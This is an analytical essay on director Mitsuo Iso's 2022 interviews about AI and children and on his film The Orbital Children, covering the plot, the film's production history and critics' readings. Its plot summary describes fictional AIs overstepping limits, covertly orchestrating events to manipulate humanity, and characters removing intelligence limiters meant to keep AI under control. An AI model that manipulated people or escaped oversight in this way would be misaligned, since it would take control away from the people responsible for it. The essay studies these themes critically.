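# Mitsuo Iso's interview remarks on AI, children and technology around The Orbital Children

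## The film, its artificial intelligences and the interviews about it

Mitsuo Iso, born in Aichi in 1966, is a Japanese animator and director. He dropped out of university, started working in the mid-1980s and became known among animators for short sequences of unusually dense movement in other people's films. He drew large parts of a giant-robot battle in *The End of Evangelion* (1997) and the first half of the tank fight in *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), for which he also designed the guns. He co-wrote one episode of the television series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995–96) and supplied story ideas for others. The first series he directed, *Den-noh Coil* (2007), follows children who use augmented-reality glasses, which overlay computer images on the ordinary street. It won the Nihon SF Taisho and the Seiun Award, both Japanese science fiction prizes. His next work as a director came out fifteen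 years later.

That work was *The Orbital Children*, in Japanese *Chikyugai Shonen Shojo* ("Extraterrestrial Boys and Girls"), a science fiction story of about three hours that Iso wrote and directed. Japanese cinemas showed it as two films, the first from 28 January 2022 and the second from 11 February. Netflix released all six episodes on 28 January. Some accounts give 20 January for the Netflix release, but they probably confuse it with a two-part documentary about the production, which premiered on 20 January according to *Making Of Mitsuo Iso's Latest Series "The Orbital Children"*, an entry in the film and television database TMDB.

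Around the release, ten months before ChatGPT came out, Iso gave a series of interviews, most of them in Japanese, about AI, the future and children who grow up with new technology. The interviewers were asking about a particular story, and his answers take that story as background.

### Seven, the implants and the limiters

The story takes place in 2045 aboard Anshin, a newly opened Japanese space hotel in low Earth orbit run by an American technology company. Its events stem from 2034, when the intelligence of Seven, an AI that had invented many useful things, rose sharply to a level it could not handle. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Orbital Children, The* recounts that Seven's newer products killed thousands of people and that the authorities destroyed it. The characters call this the Lunatic Seven incident, partly because it happened on the Moon.

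Seven draws on two ideas from writing about AI, superintelligence and the technological singularity. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all kinds of thinking. The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which machines can design better machines, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and people can no longer follow or predict events. People in the film believe that they narrowly escaped a singularity in the 2030s. Seven fits the first idea well. According to TV Tropes' *The Orbital Children*, a fan-written wiki page with the most detailed plot summary in English, a human mind cannot make sense of direct contact with such an AI, and another AI has to put its thoughts into rough words. Seven fits the second idea less closely, because its leap has no apparent cause, whereas in the usual argument for a singularity the leap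 comes from machines improving themselves.

The political response comes from the United Nations, which in the film's history relaunched itself in the 2020s to use AI against crises such as climate change. It has its own nuclear weapons. After 2034, a further version, UN2.1, makes intelligence limiters compulsory. These are 26 restrictions, designed by AIs, that keep an AI from becoming too intelligent. Removing one without authority is a crime.

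Seven left behind two other things, one of which is a set of medical implants. Fifteen children were born on the Moon before a ban on lunar births in 2031, and low gravity killed ten of them by the age of three. The other five received brain implants of Seven's design, which steadied their hormones, nerves and circulation. The implants were meant to dissolve into water and nitrogen at puberty, but they dissolved only partly and the remains turned toxic. By 2045 two of the fifteen are alive, Touya and Konoha, who are both fourteen and are on Anshin for physical therapy meant to prepare them for Earth's gravity. Nobody knows how to repair their implants, because Seven is gone and the company behind it is bankrupt.

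The other legacy is the Seven Poem, a mass of equations and sentences from Seven's last phase. Almost no one can read it, but codebreakers have recovered one line: "36.79% of all human beings must be eliminated immediately". Most people consider the Poem occult nonsense, but a hacker group called John Doe treats it as guidance from something like a god. The group believes that environmental collapse will kill everyone unless the population falls by that share.

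At the start of the story, Touya's opinions are close to John Doe's. He despises people from Earth and has been illegally tampering with the limiter on his drone, Dakky, in the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to fix the implants. Taiyo, a boy who arrives with a party of young visitors, is secretly a junior UN2.1 officer with orders to arrest Touya. From the first episode, the two fourteen-year-olds disagree about whether to limit AI, and Touya will probably die if the limits stay.

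### The comet and the lifting of the limits

In 2045, companies steer comets towards Earth to harvest water and carbon. Drones spray a comet with micromachines, which multiply into a thin layer of computers and engines over its surface. John Doe hijacks one of these comets, loads a backup copy of Seven into the layer and aims the comet at Earth. The AI that arises in the layer is Second Seven. Just after the visitors arrive at Anshin, fragments of the comet hit the station, cutting the network and opening the hull. The children have to find their way through the station with their drones and very little adult help.

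From here, decisions to give AIs more freedom drive the plot. Touya restarts Twelve, the station's limited AI. Micromachines from the comet spread through the station in a pattern associated with Seven and start to absorb it. Taiyo then merges his law-abiding drone, Bright, with Touya's illegal one, and the combined machine, Dark-Bright, clears out the micromachines. Meanwhile, UN2.1 sends an attack vessel that it describes as a rescue ship. When a nuclear weapon is fired at the comet, Second Seven disarms it.

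The station's nurse, Nasa Houston, reveals that she belongs to John Doe and wrecks the antenna the group meant to use to reach the comet's AI, Second Seven. Taiyo authorises the removal of Dark-Bright's last limiter, although his job is to enforce such limits. Dark-Bright traps Houston, who opens an airlock and lets herself be swept out into space. The half-dissolved implants turn out to allow quantum communication with Second Seven, and Dark-Bright makes contact through Konoha's implant.

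Konoha discovers that Second Seven is intelligent enough, but that everything it knows about people comes from John Doe. This discovery matters more than anything else in the film for its picture of AI. The group on the station agrees to connect Second Seven to the internet, which also removes the final limits on it. It takes in the whole record, good and bad, starts to consider individual humans rather than only humanity as a whole, and diverts the comet.

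The contact stops Konoha's heart. Touya links his implant to hers and briefly thinks at a level beyond the human, with help from Twelve, which has merged with Second Seven. He finds Konoha ready to leave her body for good because she believes this is her destiny, and he talks her out of it. Dark-Bright stays behind to dock the empty station with the comet, and both burn up in the atmosphere. The debris lowers the Earth's average temperature by one degree, which gives humanity some time.

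In the epilogue, set six months later, the "elimination" in the Poem turns out to mean emigration from Earth, with 36.79% of the population forecast to leave within fifty years. Mina, one of the visitors, had livestreamed most of the crisis to millions of people, and many of them, mainly the young, now want to live off the planet. According to TV Tropes, the comet was too small to have killed a third of humanity anyway, and Seven had deliberately designed the implants as a link to its own backup. The characters come to suspect that Seven planned the whole sequence of events. A new body, UN3.0, repeals the limiters, and Touya and Konoha go into business making safe implants for children in space. Second Seven also survives, now far more intelligent than the original, and calls the children out to meet it.

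As an argument about AI policy, the plot is lopsided. The limits nearly get everyone killed, and lifting them averts the disaster. But the film also attributes thousands of deaths to Seven, and the terrorists demand unlimited AI before the heroes do. Connecting Second Seven to the internet is a gamble that nobody aboard could have justified with evidence, and it succeeds because the script makes it succeed. A viewer needs Iso's own remarks to tell whether he thinks such a gamble would be wise, or likely to succeed, or simply the best ending for a story with children in it.

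### The interviews as evidence

Nine interviews or joint conversations from the release period are known. Eight appeared in Japanese outlets. Dengeki Online, Febri, Anime Hack, Cho Animedia and Mantan Web cover anime, games and film for fans. Gigazine and Gadget Tsushin are general web news sites with an emphasis on technology. Mu Plus belongs to *Mu*, a magazine about the occult. Netflix's own anime channel, Netflix Anime, conducted the ninth interview and had an interest in promoting the film.

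| Outlet | Date (2022) | Speaking | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Anime | around the release | Iso | English quotations in a news article |
| Dengeki Online | 25 January | Iso | Japanese, archived |
| Febri, two parts | 27 January, 1 February | Iso and the producer Tomohiko Iwase | Japanese, archived |
| Anime Hack, two parts | 27 January, 11 February | Iso and the character designer Kenichi Yoshida | Japanese, archived |
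| Cho Animedia | 28 January | Iso | Japanese, archived |
| Mu Plus | 29 January | Iso | Japanese, archived |
| Gigazine | 4 February | Iso | Japanese, on the outlet's site |
| Mantan Web | 5 February | Iso | Japanese, archived |
| Gadget Tsushin | 11 February | Iso | Japanese, archived |

Iso's remarks are hard to check without Japanese. English readers can find quotations from the Netflix Anime interview in an undated article on the entertainment site We Got This Covered, which quotes Iso at some length on space, children and his colleagues. The quotations read smoothly and are probably translated. The article is careless elsewhere, since it describes "part one" as being on Netflix when all six episodes were. The fullest interview available in English is a machine translation. Japanese speakers often omit the subject of a sentence and put the hedge ("perhaps", "I feel that") at the very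 end, so a machine translation can mistake who is doing what and lose the hedge. Both details matter in remarks about what AI will do. It is usually safe to paraphrase the general sense of such remarks but often unsafe to quote them verbatim.

The nine interviews would not be independent sources even if their English were perfect. Iso gave them all in one publicity campaign, and the dated ones fall within eighteen days. If he makes the same point to several outlets, that shows he had it ready and wanted people to hear it, but not that he had tested it or would have put it the same way to a friend.

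The setting also biases the answers, since a director promoting a hopeful film has reason to sound hopeful. Editors choose the questions, trim the replies and write the headlines for their own readers. Mu Plus ran its piece under a headline about prophecy, conspiracy and the occult as a possible hope for humanity, while Gadget Tsushin led with the idea that AI revolt is something Hollywood wishes for. Both headlines may be fair to what Iso said, but they are not a neutral sample of what was on his mind.

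Promotional interviews are still good evidence of what an author says he meant by a story, which a plot summary can't supply, and of when he said it. They also show which comparisons he uses and what he is willing to defend in public. They are much weaker evidence of how confident he is. Iso told Netflix Anime that science fiction is basically about predicting the future, and also that aiming only for reality makes it a bit boring, so a remark of his about 2045 may be a forecast, an invention he enjoys or some of each. The interviews also don't show what he thought of the chatbots that arrived at the end of 2022.

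Interviews with people who worked with Iso add a little background. The English-language anime site fullfrontal.moe interviewed Iso himself in 2017, when he mentioned that the illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov was working on the film. It later interviewed Kuvshinov and, separately, the main animator, Toshiyuki Inoue, one of Iso's closest friends. Joyet (2023), in *Producing The Orbital Children at Production +h*, interviewed Fuminori Honda, the head of the studio that made the film. That interview appeared in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. Colleagues can describe how Iso works and how the production went, but they are second-hand sources for his opinions about AI.

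## What Iso said about AI, children and the future

### Revolt and prophecy

The most quotable line on AI linked to Iso is the headline of his Gadget Tsushin interview, which translates as "AI revolt is Hollywood's wish!?" Japanese web headlines often use "!?", which lets an editor suggest a claim without fully vouching for it. The headline most likely means that film studios need machines to rebel because a rebellion supplies an enemy and a war, and that audiences have come to mistake this plot device for a forecast. If so, the remark is about films, and someone who finds killer-robot films silly can still think real AI is dangerous. The headline also contains no date or probability and doesn't mention superintelligence.

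Iso had worked in the genre himself. In 2017 he animated part of *Blade Runner Black Out 2022*, a short made to promote a Hollywood sequel. In the short, artificial humans black out Los Angeles to destroy the records that let people hunt them.

Iso's own film has a catastrophe but hardly an AI revolt. Seven killed people through the products it designed, and Second Seven is a threat because John Doe aimed its comet at the Earth. The remark about Hollywood is therefore only limited reassurance, since an AI can kill thousands of people without intending to rebel, as one does in Iso's story.

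The Mu Plus headline about prophecy, conspiracy and the occult refers to the plot. The prophecy is the Seven Poem, the conspirators are John Doe, and Mina's twelve-year-old brother, Hiroshi, is a harmless conspiracy enthusiast. An occult magazine would naturally choose this angle, but it does draw attention to an oddity in the story, which is that John Doe is right that the Poem means something, even though killing people over it is wrong. If an AI is far more intelligent than anyone who could check its work, its output looks much like an oracle's, and people may believe it or scoff at it with little evidence either way. That is an inference from the story, and the headline doesn't show that Iso would apply it to actual AI.

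### The frame

Iso told Gigazine that people narrow their own world by filtering the information that reaches them, and he likened this to the "frame" in AI terminology.

The term comes from the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out what is relevant to a task and ignore the rest. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version of it in 1969. They found that for a machine to reason about its actions in formal logic, they had to write down everything an action does not change as well as what it does.

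Suppose a drone on a space station has to fetch a spacesuit from behind a closed door. Its programmers give it a rule that opening the door makes the door open. From that rule, the drone can't work out by logic alone that the suit is still there and still white, or that the lights are still on. Each of these facts needs its own rule. If the programmers describe the station with 50 facts and give the drone 20 actions, they may need close to 50 × 20 = 1,000 rules, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

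Logicians later found compact ways to write "nothing else changes". The wider problem is harder because some side effects matter a great deal. If there is a vacuum behind the door and the drone ignores side effects, it opens the door and empties the corridor of air. But if it first checks every possible side effect, including whether the door will change the colour of the walls, the people waiting for the suit run out of oxygen before it finishes. A longer list of things to ignore doesn't help much, since the drone then has to work through the list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a similar story in 1984 about a robot, a bomb and a wagon. A person would simply think of the air. Current AI models also manage a good deal of this everyday judgement, which they learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from hand-written rules.

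A frame, in this wider sense, is the boundary a thinker draws around what counts as relevant. The engineers' machines had no such boundary and were overwhelmed by facts, whereas Iso worried about people whose boundary is too narrow. They can both be right, because the same filter that lets someone act quickly also hides whatever falls outside it. Iso used AI vocabulary to make a point about people, not about what AI systems can or can't do.

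The remark also closely fits the film's turning point. Second Seven is intelligent enough to understand people, but it knows humanity only through John Doe, and it changes course once it can read everything else. Whether or not Iso had that scene in mind, the idea of the frame explains why the dangerous AI in this story needs more information rather than a tighter limiter.

The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing more to caring more. An AI that had read everything about people would understand them better, but it could use that wider frame to help them or to manipulate them, as a good con artist does. Second Seven turns out well in the film, but neither the film nor the Gigazine remark explains why knowing more would make an AI care more.

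### Children, YouTubers and the convenience store

Iso's most direct statement about real AI, in the Netflix Anime interview, is about children. He expected them to use whatever interests them, sometimes in ways that confound adults. He expected space and AI to be among the new things to arrive, and We Got This Covered quotes him as saying, "I bet children will use those products in unexpected ways." *The Orbital Children Revives a Lost Love for Space Anime* (Himmelheber, 2022), a review on Anime Corner, includes the same passage with "these" instead of "those". The two versions are so similar that they must come from one English text, so the review doesn't independently confirm the wording.

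Iso's prediction is hard to get wrong, because he named no product, use or date, and children have so far surprised adults with how they use most gadgets. It does imply that a company can't fully decide in advance what its AI product is for, because users will have their own ideas. Iso didn't say whether those ideas would be good for the children or for anyone else.

In the film they mostly are. Touya's illegal tampering with his drone helps the people on the station survive. Himmelheber considers encouraging children's minds the main theme, and points to a crew member who finds Touya frightening because his imagination goes beyond what the adults can follow. The review also quotes a line, which it credits to Konoha, that a child's mind should be encouraged and not suppressed. The Netflix remark doesn't support extending this idea to the AIs, although an intelligence limiter also suppresses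 a mind. In that remark, children are users and AI is a product, like a trip to space.

Iso made the heroes children because he guessed that ordinary families would go to space once it became a business. He told Netflix that the people who went to space in older anime were mostly professionals such as researchers and soldiers, which he thought of as very "20th century".

At first Iso doubted that young Japanese people would want to go to space. He was thinking of the Yutori generation, and assumed they would not go. *Yutori* means roughly "room to breathe", and it was the name for a school reform that cut the curriculum and ended Saturday classes in 2002 to take pressure off pupils. The government began to reverse it around 2011, after a long argument about falling standards. People who went through school in those years gained a reputation for lacking ambition, a criticism older people often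 make of younger ones.

YouTubers changed Iso's mind and inspired the character Mina, a fourteen-year-old who calls herself a Space Tuber, wants 100 million followers and panics when the internet fails. She dislikes space but goes because the trip is good for her channel. That motive is enough for Iso's purposes, even though it has nothing to do with exploration.

The station's internet connection and convenience store reflect the same idea, that if young people won't give up ordinary comforts to go to space, someone can put those comforts there first. The idea also appears in Gadget Tsushin's headline, which mentions a space that even the Yutori generation would want to visit.

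By 2045 the real Yutori generation will be in their forties and fifties, old enough to be Mina's parents. Iso took a kind of young person he could see around him and placed them a generation later. His idea gained some support just before the release, when the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa spent twelve days in orbit in December 2021 and made YouTube videos on the International Space Station. Maezawa was 46 and had paid for the trip, so his example shows that people will film themselves in space, but not that reluctant teenagers will go.

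Himmelheber concedes in the review that many viewers may have found Mina annoying, but says she knows as little about space as they do, so the script can use her to explain the complicated science in simpler terms. This is compatible with Iso's account, which is about where the character came from.

The film's gadgets are consumer goods in much the same way. The Mu Plus interview covers the Smart, the successor to the phone, which turns the palm and the back of the hand into a screen. In the printed version, tiny machines arrange themselves into circuits on the skin. The circuits gradually stop working, and the wearer has them printed again. Self-organising micromachines also invade the station, but the children see the ones on their hands as just something to top up.

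### Against dystopias

Iso told Gigazine that science fiction had already produced dystopias many times and that it was time for a bright future. He included his own work in this. An early plot that he later dropped was much darker, and he had come to think of it as a 20th-century story. He also thought technology should make people happy.

Iso makes two separate claims here, and neither is a forecast. The first is about filmmaking. If every other film about the future ends in ruins, another one will bore people, and a director looking for something fresh will try hope. That may be good advice for directors, but the number of dystopian films isn't evidence of how likely a real dystopia is. The second claim gives a standard for judging real technology, including AI, and a product that is merely powerful or profitable fails it. Iso's wording, at least in its general sense, is about what technology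 is for, so it doesn't imply that AI will meet the standard.

An obvious objection is that stories about disasters can lead people to prevent them, so a writer who gives up dystopias because they are stale also gives up the warning. Iso's film partly answers this objection, since it contains plenty of warnings and is bright only by the end. Most of the children born on the Moon die, and the implants that kept the last two alive begin to poison them, but the film lets its characters recover from what went wrong.

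### Science fiction and prediction

Iso also argued that science fiction had suffered because people demanded accurate predictions from it. His example was his own series, *Den-noh Coil*. When an augmented-reality game became a hit, people began to say the series had been ten years early. The game was presumably *Pokémon Go*, released in 2016, nine years after the series.

Geek Native's *Extra-Terrestrial Boys & Girls marks Den-noh Coil's Mituso Iso return*, a news item from before the new film's release, is a typical example of this kind of praise. It credits *Den-noh Coil* with a sharp eye for the near future and with having predicted many of today's technologies. The compliment is sincere, and it illustrates what Iso was objecting to. The series did not change between 2007 and 2016, but its reputation for prediction rose because another company released a successful game. If the game had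 flopped, the same series would have been considered a worse prediction.

*Pokémon Go* only loosely matched *Den-noh Coil*. The series is set in 2026 and its children wear special glasses all day, while *Pokémon Go* players looked at their phones. People who judge fiction by its accuracy tend to count loose matches as hits and forget the misses, so even writers credited with a correct prediction learn little about how well they predicted.

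There is little evidence for the bigger claim that the demand for accuracy harmed the whole genre. Space stories had become scarce in anime. Himmelheber counts eight space series since the start of 2020, compared with thirty *isekai* series, in which the hero is transported to another world, since the start of 2021. But the counts don't establish the cause, and Iso gave Netflix a simpler one when he said that people had grown a bit tired of space and the young had lost interest. That would explain the decline even if critics who wanted forecasts had no effect on it.

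When Iso told Netflix that science fiction is "basically about predicting the future", he probably meant something different by prediction than he did in his complaint about it. He went on to say that he has fun thinking about how the future will be and wants viewers to enjoy that too. Himmelheber also reports him saying that the most fun is to mix fiction and reality. For Iso, predicting seems to be something a writer does and an audience joins in with, and his objection was to grading the result.

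Two headlines point the same way. Cho Animedia's headline quoted him to the effect that the change beyond the unknown is interesting, which suggests he isn't trying to be proved right. In 2008, after *Den-noh Coil* won the Nihon SF Taisho, the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun headed its profile of him with a phrase about approaching the truth through the lie of a story.

The two statements are consistent, then, but if Iso doesn't want to be judged on whether his imagined futures come true, he can't take credit when one does. Nobody should quote the film as his estimate of what AI will be like in 2045, either. Its timeline was already wrong before it opened. In the film's history, companies began developing Mars commercially in the 2010s, and Iso knew in 2022 that they hadn't.

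Fiction can also affect the future by inspiring people who enjoyed it to build things. *Den-noh Coil* had a marked influence on engineers and artists who work with augmented and virtual reality, and in 2021 Iso judged an award in that field. This influence is a better argument for bright stories than fatigue with dystopias is, because a hopeful picture of AI might give its builders something to aim at. It also makes it more important to get that picture right. An engineer might conclude from a scene in *The Orbital Children* that a dangerous AI needs only an internet connection, but going by Iso's own account of science fiction, he wrote that scene partly for fun.

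## What the interviews say about the film's long development

### Eight years

Iso started work on *The Orbital Children* at the beginning of 2014. He had spent several years discussing his next work with Tomohiko Iwase, a producer at Avex Pictures, the animation arm of a Japanese music company. According to their joint interview in Febri, Iso began writing a proposal after seeing *Gravity*, Alfonso Cuarón's film about an astronaut stranded in orbit, which had opened in Japan in December 2013. Seeing it convinced him that a story set in space no longer had to be science fiction. The film's characters depend on shuttles, stations and capsules much like real ones, and it has no AI.

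Eight years passed between early 2014 and the release, but Polygon's review described the film as "over a decade in the making". Interviewers from fullfrontal.moe also told Toshiyuki Inoue, the main animator, that Iso had been working on it for over ten years. Inoue replied that he had first heard of it about two years earlier. The longer figure probably includes Iso's earlier talks with Iwase, or the time since *Den-noh Coil*.

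Iso did not spend all eight years on this story. In 2016 he presented it in an anime magazine alongside another original project, about pirates and dodos on Réunion, which he planned to make with a French studio. He put that project on hold when *The Orbital Children* went ahead. Also in 2016, he approached Kenichi Yoshida, a character designer he had known at Studio Ghibli, and showed him fourteen possible projects. Yoshida immediately picked *The Orbital Children*.

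Yoshida explained his choice to Full Frontal (fullfrontal.moe). He felt that people everywhere had come to see life in space as impossible, and that giving up on it could only lead to bad things. He thought children would still want to go if they could, so he wanted to make something that kept them interested. Yoshida was not much involved in writing the story, but Iso used his reactions to decide much of it, including the characters' roles.

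Around 2017 and 2018 Iso had a small room at Signal.MD, the animation studio originally due to make the film. Ilya Kuvshinov, who was working there on another film, told fullfrontal.moe that Iso kept showing his sketches to younger colleagues and asking what they thought of the story. He wanted to know how their generation felt about moving to space. Kuvshinov, who is Russian, believed Iso was also comparing people who see no reason to leave Earth with Japanese people who are comfortable in Japan and see no reason to live abroad. His account supports Iso's later remarks in the publicity interviews about reluctant young people, since it describes Iso asking the question several years before he had a film to promote.

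Avex announced the film in May 2018, but production at Signal.MD then stopped. Money was a large part of the difficulty, because a story for young people that isn't based on a comic or novel is hard to finance in Japan. Iwase decided to aim for a worldwide audience because he thought there was still demand abroad. Fuminori Honda, a producer who had left Signal.MD, went into personal debt to set up a new studio, Production +h, and took over the film. He told Full Frontal that he had no plans for a studio before March 2020, and that he founded it once Avex had secured a pre-sales deal, in which buyers committed to the film before it was made.

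In October 2020 the producers announced that full production had begun. Inoue drew his first three shots that December, while he was still working on a Hayao Miyazaki film, and then worked on *The Orbital Children* in earnest until September 2021. Most of the animation therefore seems to date from the last year and a half of the eight years.

### The plot with fifty survivors

In Iso's first plot, a comet crashes into the Earth and the only survivors are fifty children on a school trip to a space station. They eventually settle on the Moon. The main characters are Touya and a girl his age called Nasa. In the finished film, Nasa is a 21-year-old nurse and a member of John Doe.

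Iso maintained that the fundamentals of the story never changed, and the finished film does keep the same outline, with a comet, children cut off on a station and people leaving the Earth. But the reason for leaving changed. In the early plot the children are the last humans and move to the Moon because they have no home to return to, whereas in the film's epilogue the Earth has survived and the first settlers leave because they want to.

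Iso dropped the early version as a 20th-century story, at a time when he had come to think science fiction had enough dystopias. Its dead Earth was presumably what made it seem dated to him. He also complained to Netflix that only professionals went to space in older space anime, but the early plot already had schoolchildren in orbit.

### A hundred drafts

Script meetings alone took about five years. Iso wrote around 100 drafts, compared with about 30 for *Den-noh Coil*, which is more than three times as long.

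The 100 drafts were different versions of the plot, not rounds of polishing. Iso writes many versions to find storylines he had not thought of, then judges each one as if he were in the audience. This slow method explains how the story could keep its outline while so much inside it changed. It also makes it hard to date any particular idea, because an idea could appear in one draft, disappear in the next and return a year later.

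Specialists advised on the science. When Iso had an idea, he listened to them and then decided for himself whether to use it. He followed a few basic rules but otherwise put fun ahead of realism. He then worked out a story that made the most of the ideas he had kept, which reversed the usual procedure. The experts' involvement is therefore only weak evidence that any given technology in the film is plausible. For example, an adviser could have objected to Konoha's half-dissolved implant working as a quantum link to a comet, and Iso could have kept it anyway because he needed it for the climax.

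Iso was evidently still taking ideas from news about real technology years after the first proposal. Yoshida recalled that Iso rejected his early spacesuits as too serious or too much like *Gundam*, the long-running giant-robot franchise they had both worked on. They ended up with something closer to a hooded jacket with a life-support system. Partway through the design work, Iso saw that SpaceX's suits had gloves that zipped off, and he was so impressed that he and Yoshida added the same feature to theirs.

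Inoue believed that the script was finished by the time he heard about the film, probably around the start of 2020. Kuvshinov's account suggests that it was still changing during production. Designs, storyboards and animation went on at the same time, while Iso polished the story, characters changed names and the robots changed a lot. Kuvshinov storyboarded the second episode before the team had settled the layout of the station. He spent months on the storyboard, and Iso then spent months redrawing it.

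### Six hours into three

The client had ordered six twenty-minute episodes, but Iso had about six hours of material. He tried to cut it to two hours, the length of an ordinary feature film, and could only get it down to three.

Honda objected when his interviewer suggested that the film had ended up shorter than planned. He said Iso's script was too interesting to fit the slots, so the episodes grew to about thirty minutes each and the film became "more like a short one that got lengthened". The two men's accounts are consistent, because Honda was measuring from the two hours the client had ordered and Iso from the six he wanted to make.

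The team also cut heavily within episodes. Kuvshinov remembered the second episode running to nearly 45 minutes before the team shortened it and moved some of it elsewhere. They moved a scene in which characters lay flowers in front of a crater from the beginning of that episode to the fourth episode. Kuvshinov's original version of the scene is in a storyboard book that came with the Blu-ray.

Iso regretted losing the events that lead up to the accident in the first episode, along with much of the daily life in space. He also lost several scenes, especially towards the end, that he considered important to the plot and theme. He considers the released story complete, but told Gigazine that he would love to release a director's cut if he got the chance. Honda attributed the cuts to the schedule and budget, and said he would also love to make a complete version.

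Iso says where the lost scenes came in the story but not what they were about, so it's unclear whether any concerned AI. Some of those near the end probably did, because AI drives most of what happens in the last two episodes. A scene that mattered to the theme might have given the missing reason for Second Seven's change of heart, but it could equally have been about Touya and Konoha.

Two Japanese books are the most likely places to find an answer. *The Orbital Children Production Notes* came out under Iso's name in August 2022, and a book on his preproduction work across his career followed in August 2023. The first is more useful for working out when ideas originated, because it came out three months before ChatGPT and so can't have been influenced by hindsight about chatbots.

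### When the AI came in

The accounts of 2014 to 2016 are about space, and they don't securely place any of the film's AI elements in those years. *Gravity* prompted the first proposal, Iso's summary of the early plot includes a comet and children but no AI, and Yoshida chose the project in 2016 because it had people going into space. As late as May 2018, the news site Comic Natalie announced the film with a headline about boys and girls left behind in space.

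The early plot could also have worked without AI, since a comet can destroy the Earth on its own. The finished plot needs AI because the children save the Earth by giving the comet's AI a better understanding of people, and so turn the comet aside. AI may have become central when Iso gave up the dystopia, because it gave his characters someone to persuade.

That is only a guess from comparing two plots. A summary of a sentence or two leaves out most of a story, so the early version could have had a thinking station computer, or even Seven, that Iso didn't think worth mentioning. Headlines and announcements simplify too, and Yoshida was explaining what attracted him, not listing the proposal's contents. He also described himself as a science fiction fan who is bad at science.

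Iso's colleagues Honda, Yoshida and Kuvshinov didn't mention AI when they looked back on the film in interviews with Full Frontal (2023), and the interviewers didn't ask about it. The interviews were published in June and July, more than six months after ChatGPT came out, and discussed space, children, drawing, budgets and robots at length.

The latest possible date is much more certain. If Inoue was right about the script, the main AI plot existed by about the start of 2020, a few months before OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that first drew wide attention outside the field. Even if Iso kept changing the story during production, he had to settle it in time for the animators, who were drawing it in 2021. The intelligence limiters, UN2.1, the Seven Poem and Second Seven all came before ChatGPT, although the interviews don't show the order in which Iso thought of them.

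Iso could have come to these ideas without seeing a chatbot. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045, the year the film is set. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made the dangers of such an AI widely known, came out in 2014, just as Iso was starting. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which made AI front-page news in East Asia. Any of these could have influenced the drafts, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

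The scene in which Second Seven takes in the whole internet is the one most likely to remind a viewer of ChatGPT, though Iso can't have based it on ChatGPT. He could have based it on earlier research, since OpenAI had trained a language model on text from millions of web pages by 2019, while his story was still changing. He could also have drawn on the science fiction he grew up on, where an AI that learns about humanity by reading everything is an old idea.

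## How critics read the film's AI before and after ChatGPT

There was little English-language criticism of the film, and most of it appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The film's page on the review aggregator Rotten Tomatoes, *Season 1*, lists only four reviews by professional critics. One of them, Kate Sánchez's review for the site But Why Tho, was among the earliest reactions, published on 28 January 2022, the day the film came out. Rotten Tomatoes dates it to April 2023, which makes it look as if it was written after ChatGPT's release.

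### Warning, benefactor or plot device

In *The Orbital Children is a Look at the Future*, Sánchez (2022) read Seven as a warning, but she thought the film's science fiction covered well-explored ground. The danger she described was that an AI and the people engaging with it would conclude that humanity needs to be saved from itself. She was right to include the people, given John Doe's part in the plot.

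Rafael Motamayor was less interested in the danger. In SlashFilm's *The Orbital Children Is A Complex, Thrilling Sci-Fi Adventure About Technology*, from March 2022, he mentioned Seven mainly as the source of the Poem and of the idea that humanity must leave its cradle to survive, which makes Seven closer to a plot device. The cradle image comes from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote that the Earth is humanity's cradle but that nobody can live in a cradle forever. Motamayor took the cradle to mean any comfort zone. He saw the film's technologies as tools with good and bad sides, still subject to human error, and raised no objection to the plot. Toussaint Egan, writing for Polygon on 4 February, called the film "a triumph of imagination and craft", as quoted by Rotten Tomatoes, but the quote doesn't show what he thought of Seven.

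Anime News Network, a large English-language news site, published two pieces. In one of them, a discussion column from 1 February titled *The Deep Themes of Orbital Children*, Dupree and Thomas treated Seven as a warning about the people who believe in it. Early in the film, Touya asks his uncle whether God exists in space, and they joked that humans would make an AI god instead. They thought the John Doe plot captured the real habit of considering technology infallible even though fallible people made it.

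They found the same fallibility in small details of the station. The emergency shelters are missing their spacesuits, and builders have left supplies in a vital escape passage. The implant company is bankrupt, so the children can't get compensation. None of these failures requires a superintelligence, and the first two make the comet strike much more dangerous.

Eight days later, Dupree and Jing, in *The Orbital Children Ending Explained*, described Seven as an AI that went rogue when its intellect outgrew its own control, but ultimately treated it as a benefactor. In their account, the threat of mass death was a "double bluff". Seven arranged a crisis and a villain to hold the world's attention and make Mina famous, so that she would inspire people to settle in space and the Earth's population would fall without anyone being killed.

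They also said Seven suddenly became superintelligent by connecting with versions of itself in parallel timelines, as Touya and Konoha briefly do at the climax.

Seven is hard to see as a benefactor because its products killed thousands of people in the 2030s. Perhaps those deaths were an accident and the later plan was kind, but an AI that could arrange events on a space station a decade ahead should presumably have foreseen that its inventions would kill people.

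A blogger who writes as Guardian Enzo at Lost in Anime had a less comforting view in February 2022. He thought the critical moment of the finale was when Touya begs for a way to save Konoha, and Second Seven replies through Twelve that "it's not important". He concluded that Second Seven had learned to distinguish humans from humanity, but that the distinction remained alien to it. His reading fits the reply better than Dupree and Jing's view that the children taught the AI empathy, and suggests that the AI's greater knowledge had not made it more caring.

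Guardian Enzo still credited Second Seven with a sacrifice. He noted that both it and the original Seven predicted their own deaths and did nothing to prevent them, and he described Second Seven's end as effectively a suicide in the service of humanity. Second Seven survives in the epilogue, however, which complicates this reading.

Guardian Enzo considered the film a masterpiece but didn't read its hopefulness as a prediction. He cited an interview in which Iso called fiction a cradle that protected him from his own negativity about the world, an idea Iso partly credited to the novelist Haruki Murakami. Guardian Enzo thought Iso was offering viewers a few hours of hope and didn't expect anyone to follow the path he suggested. If so, the friendly AI at the end is part of that hope, and Iso could have written it while expecting something worse.

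### The sudden turn

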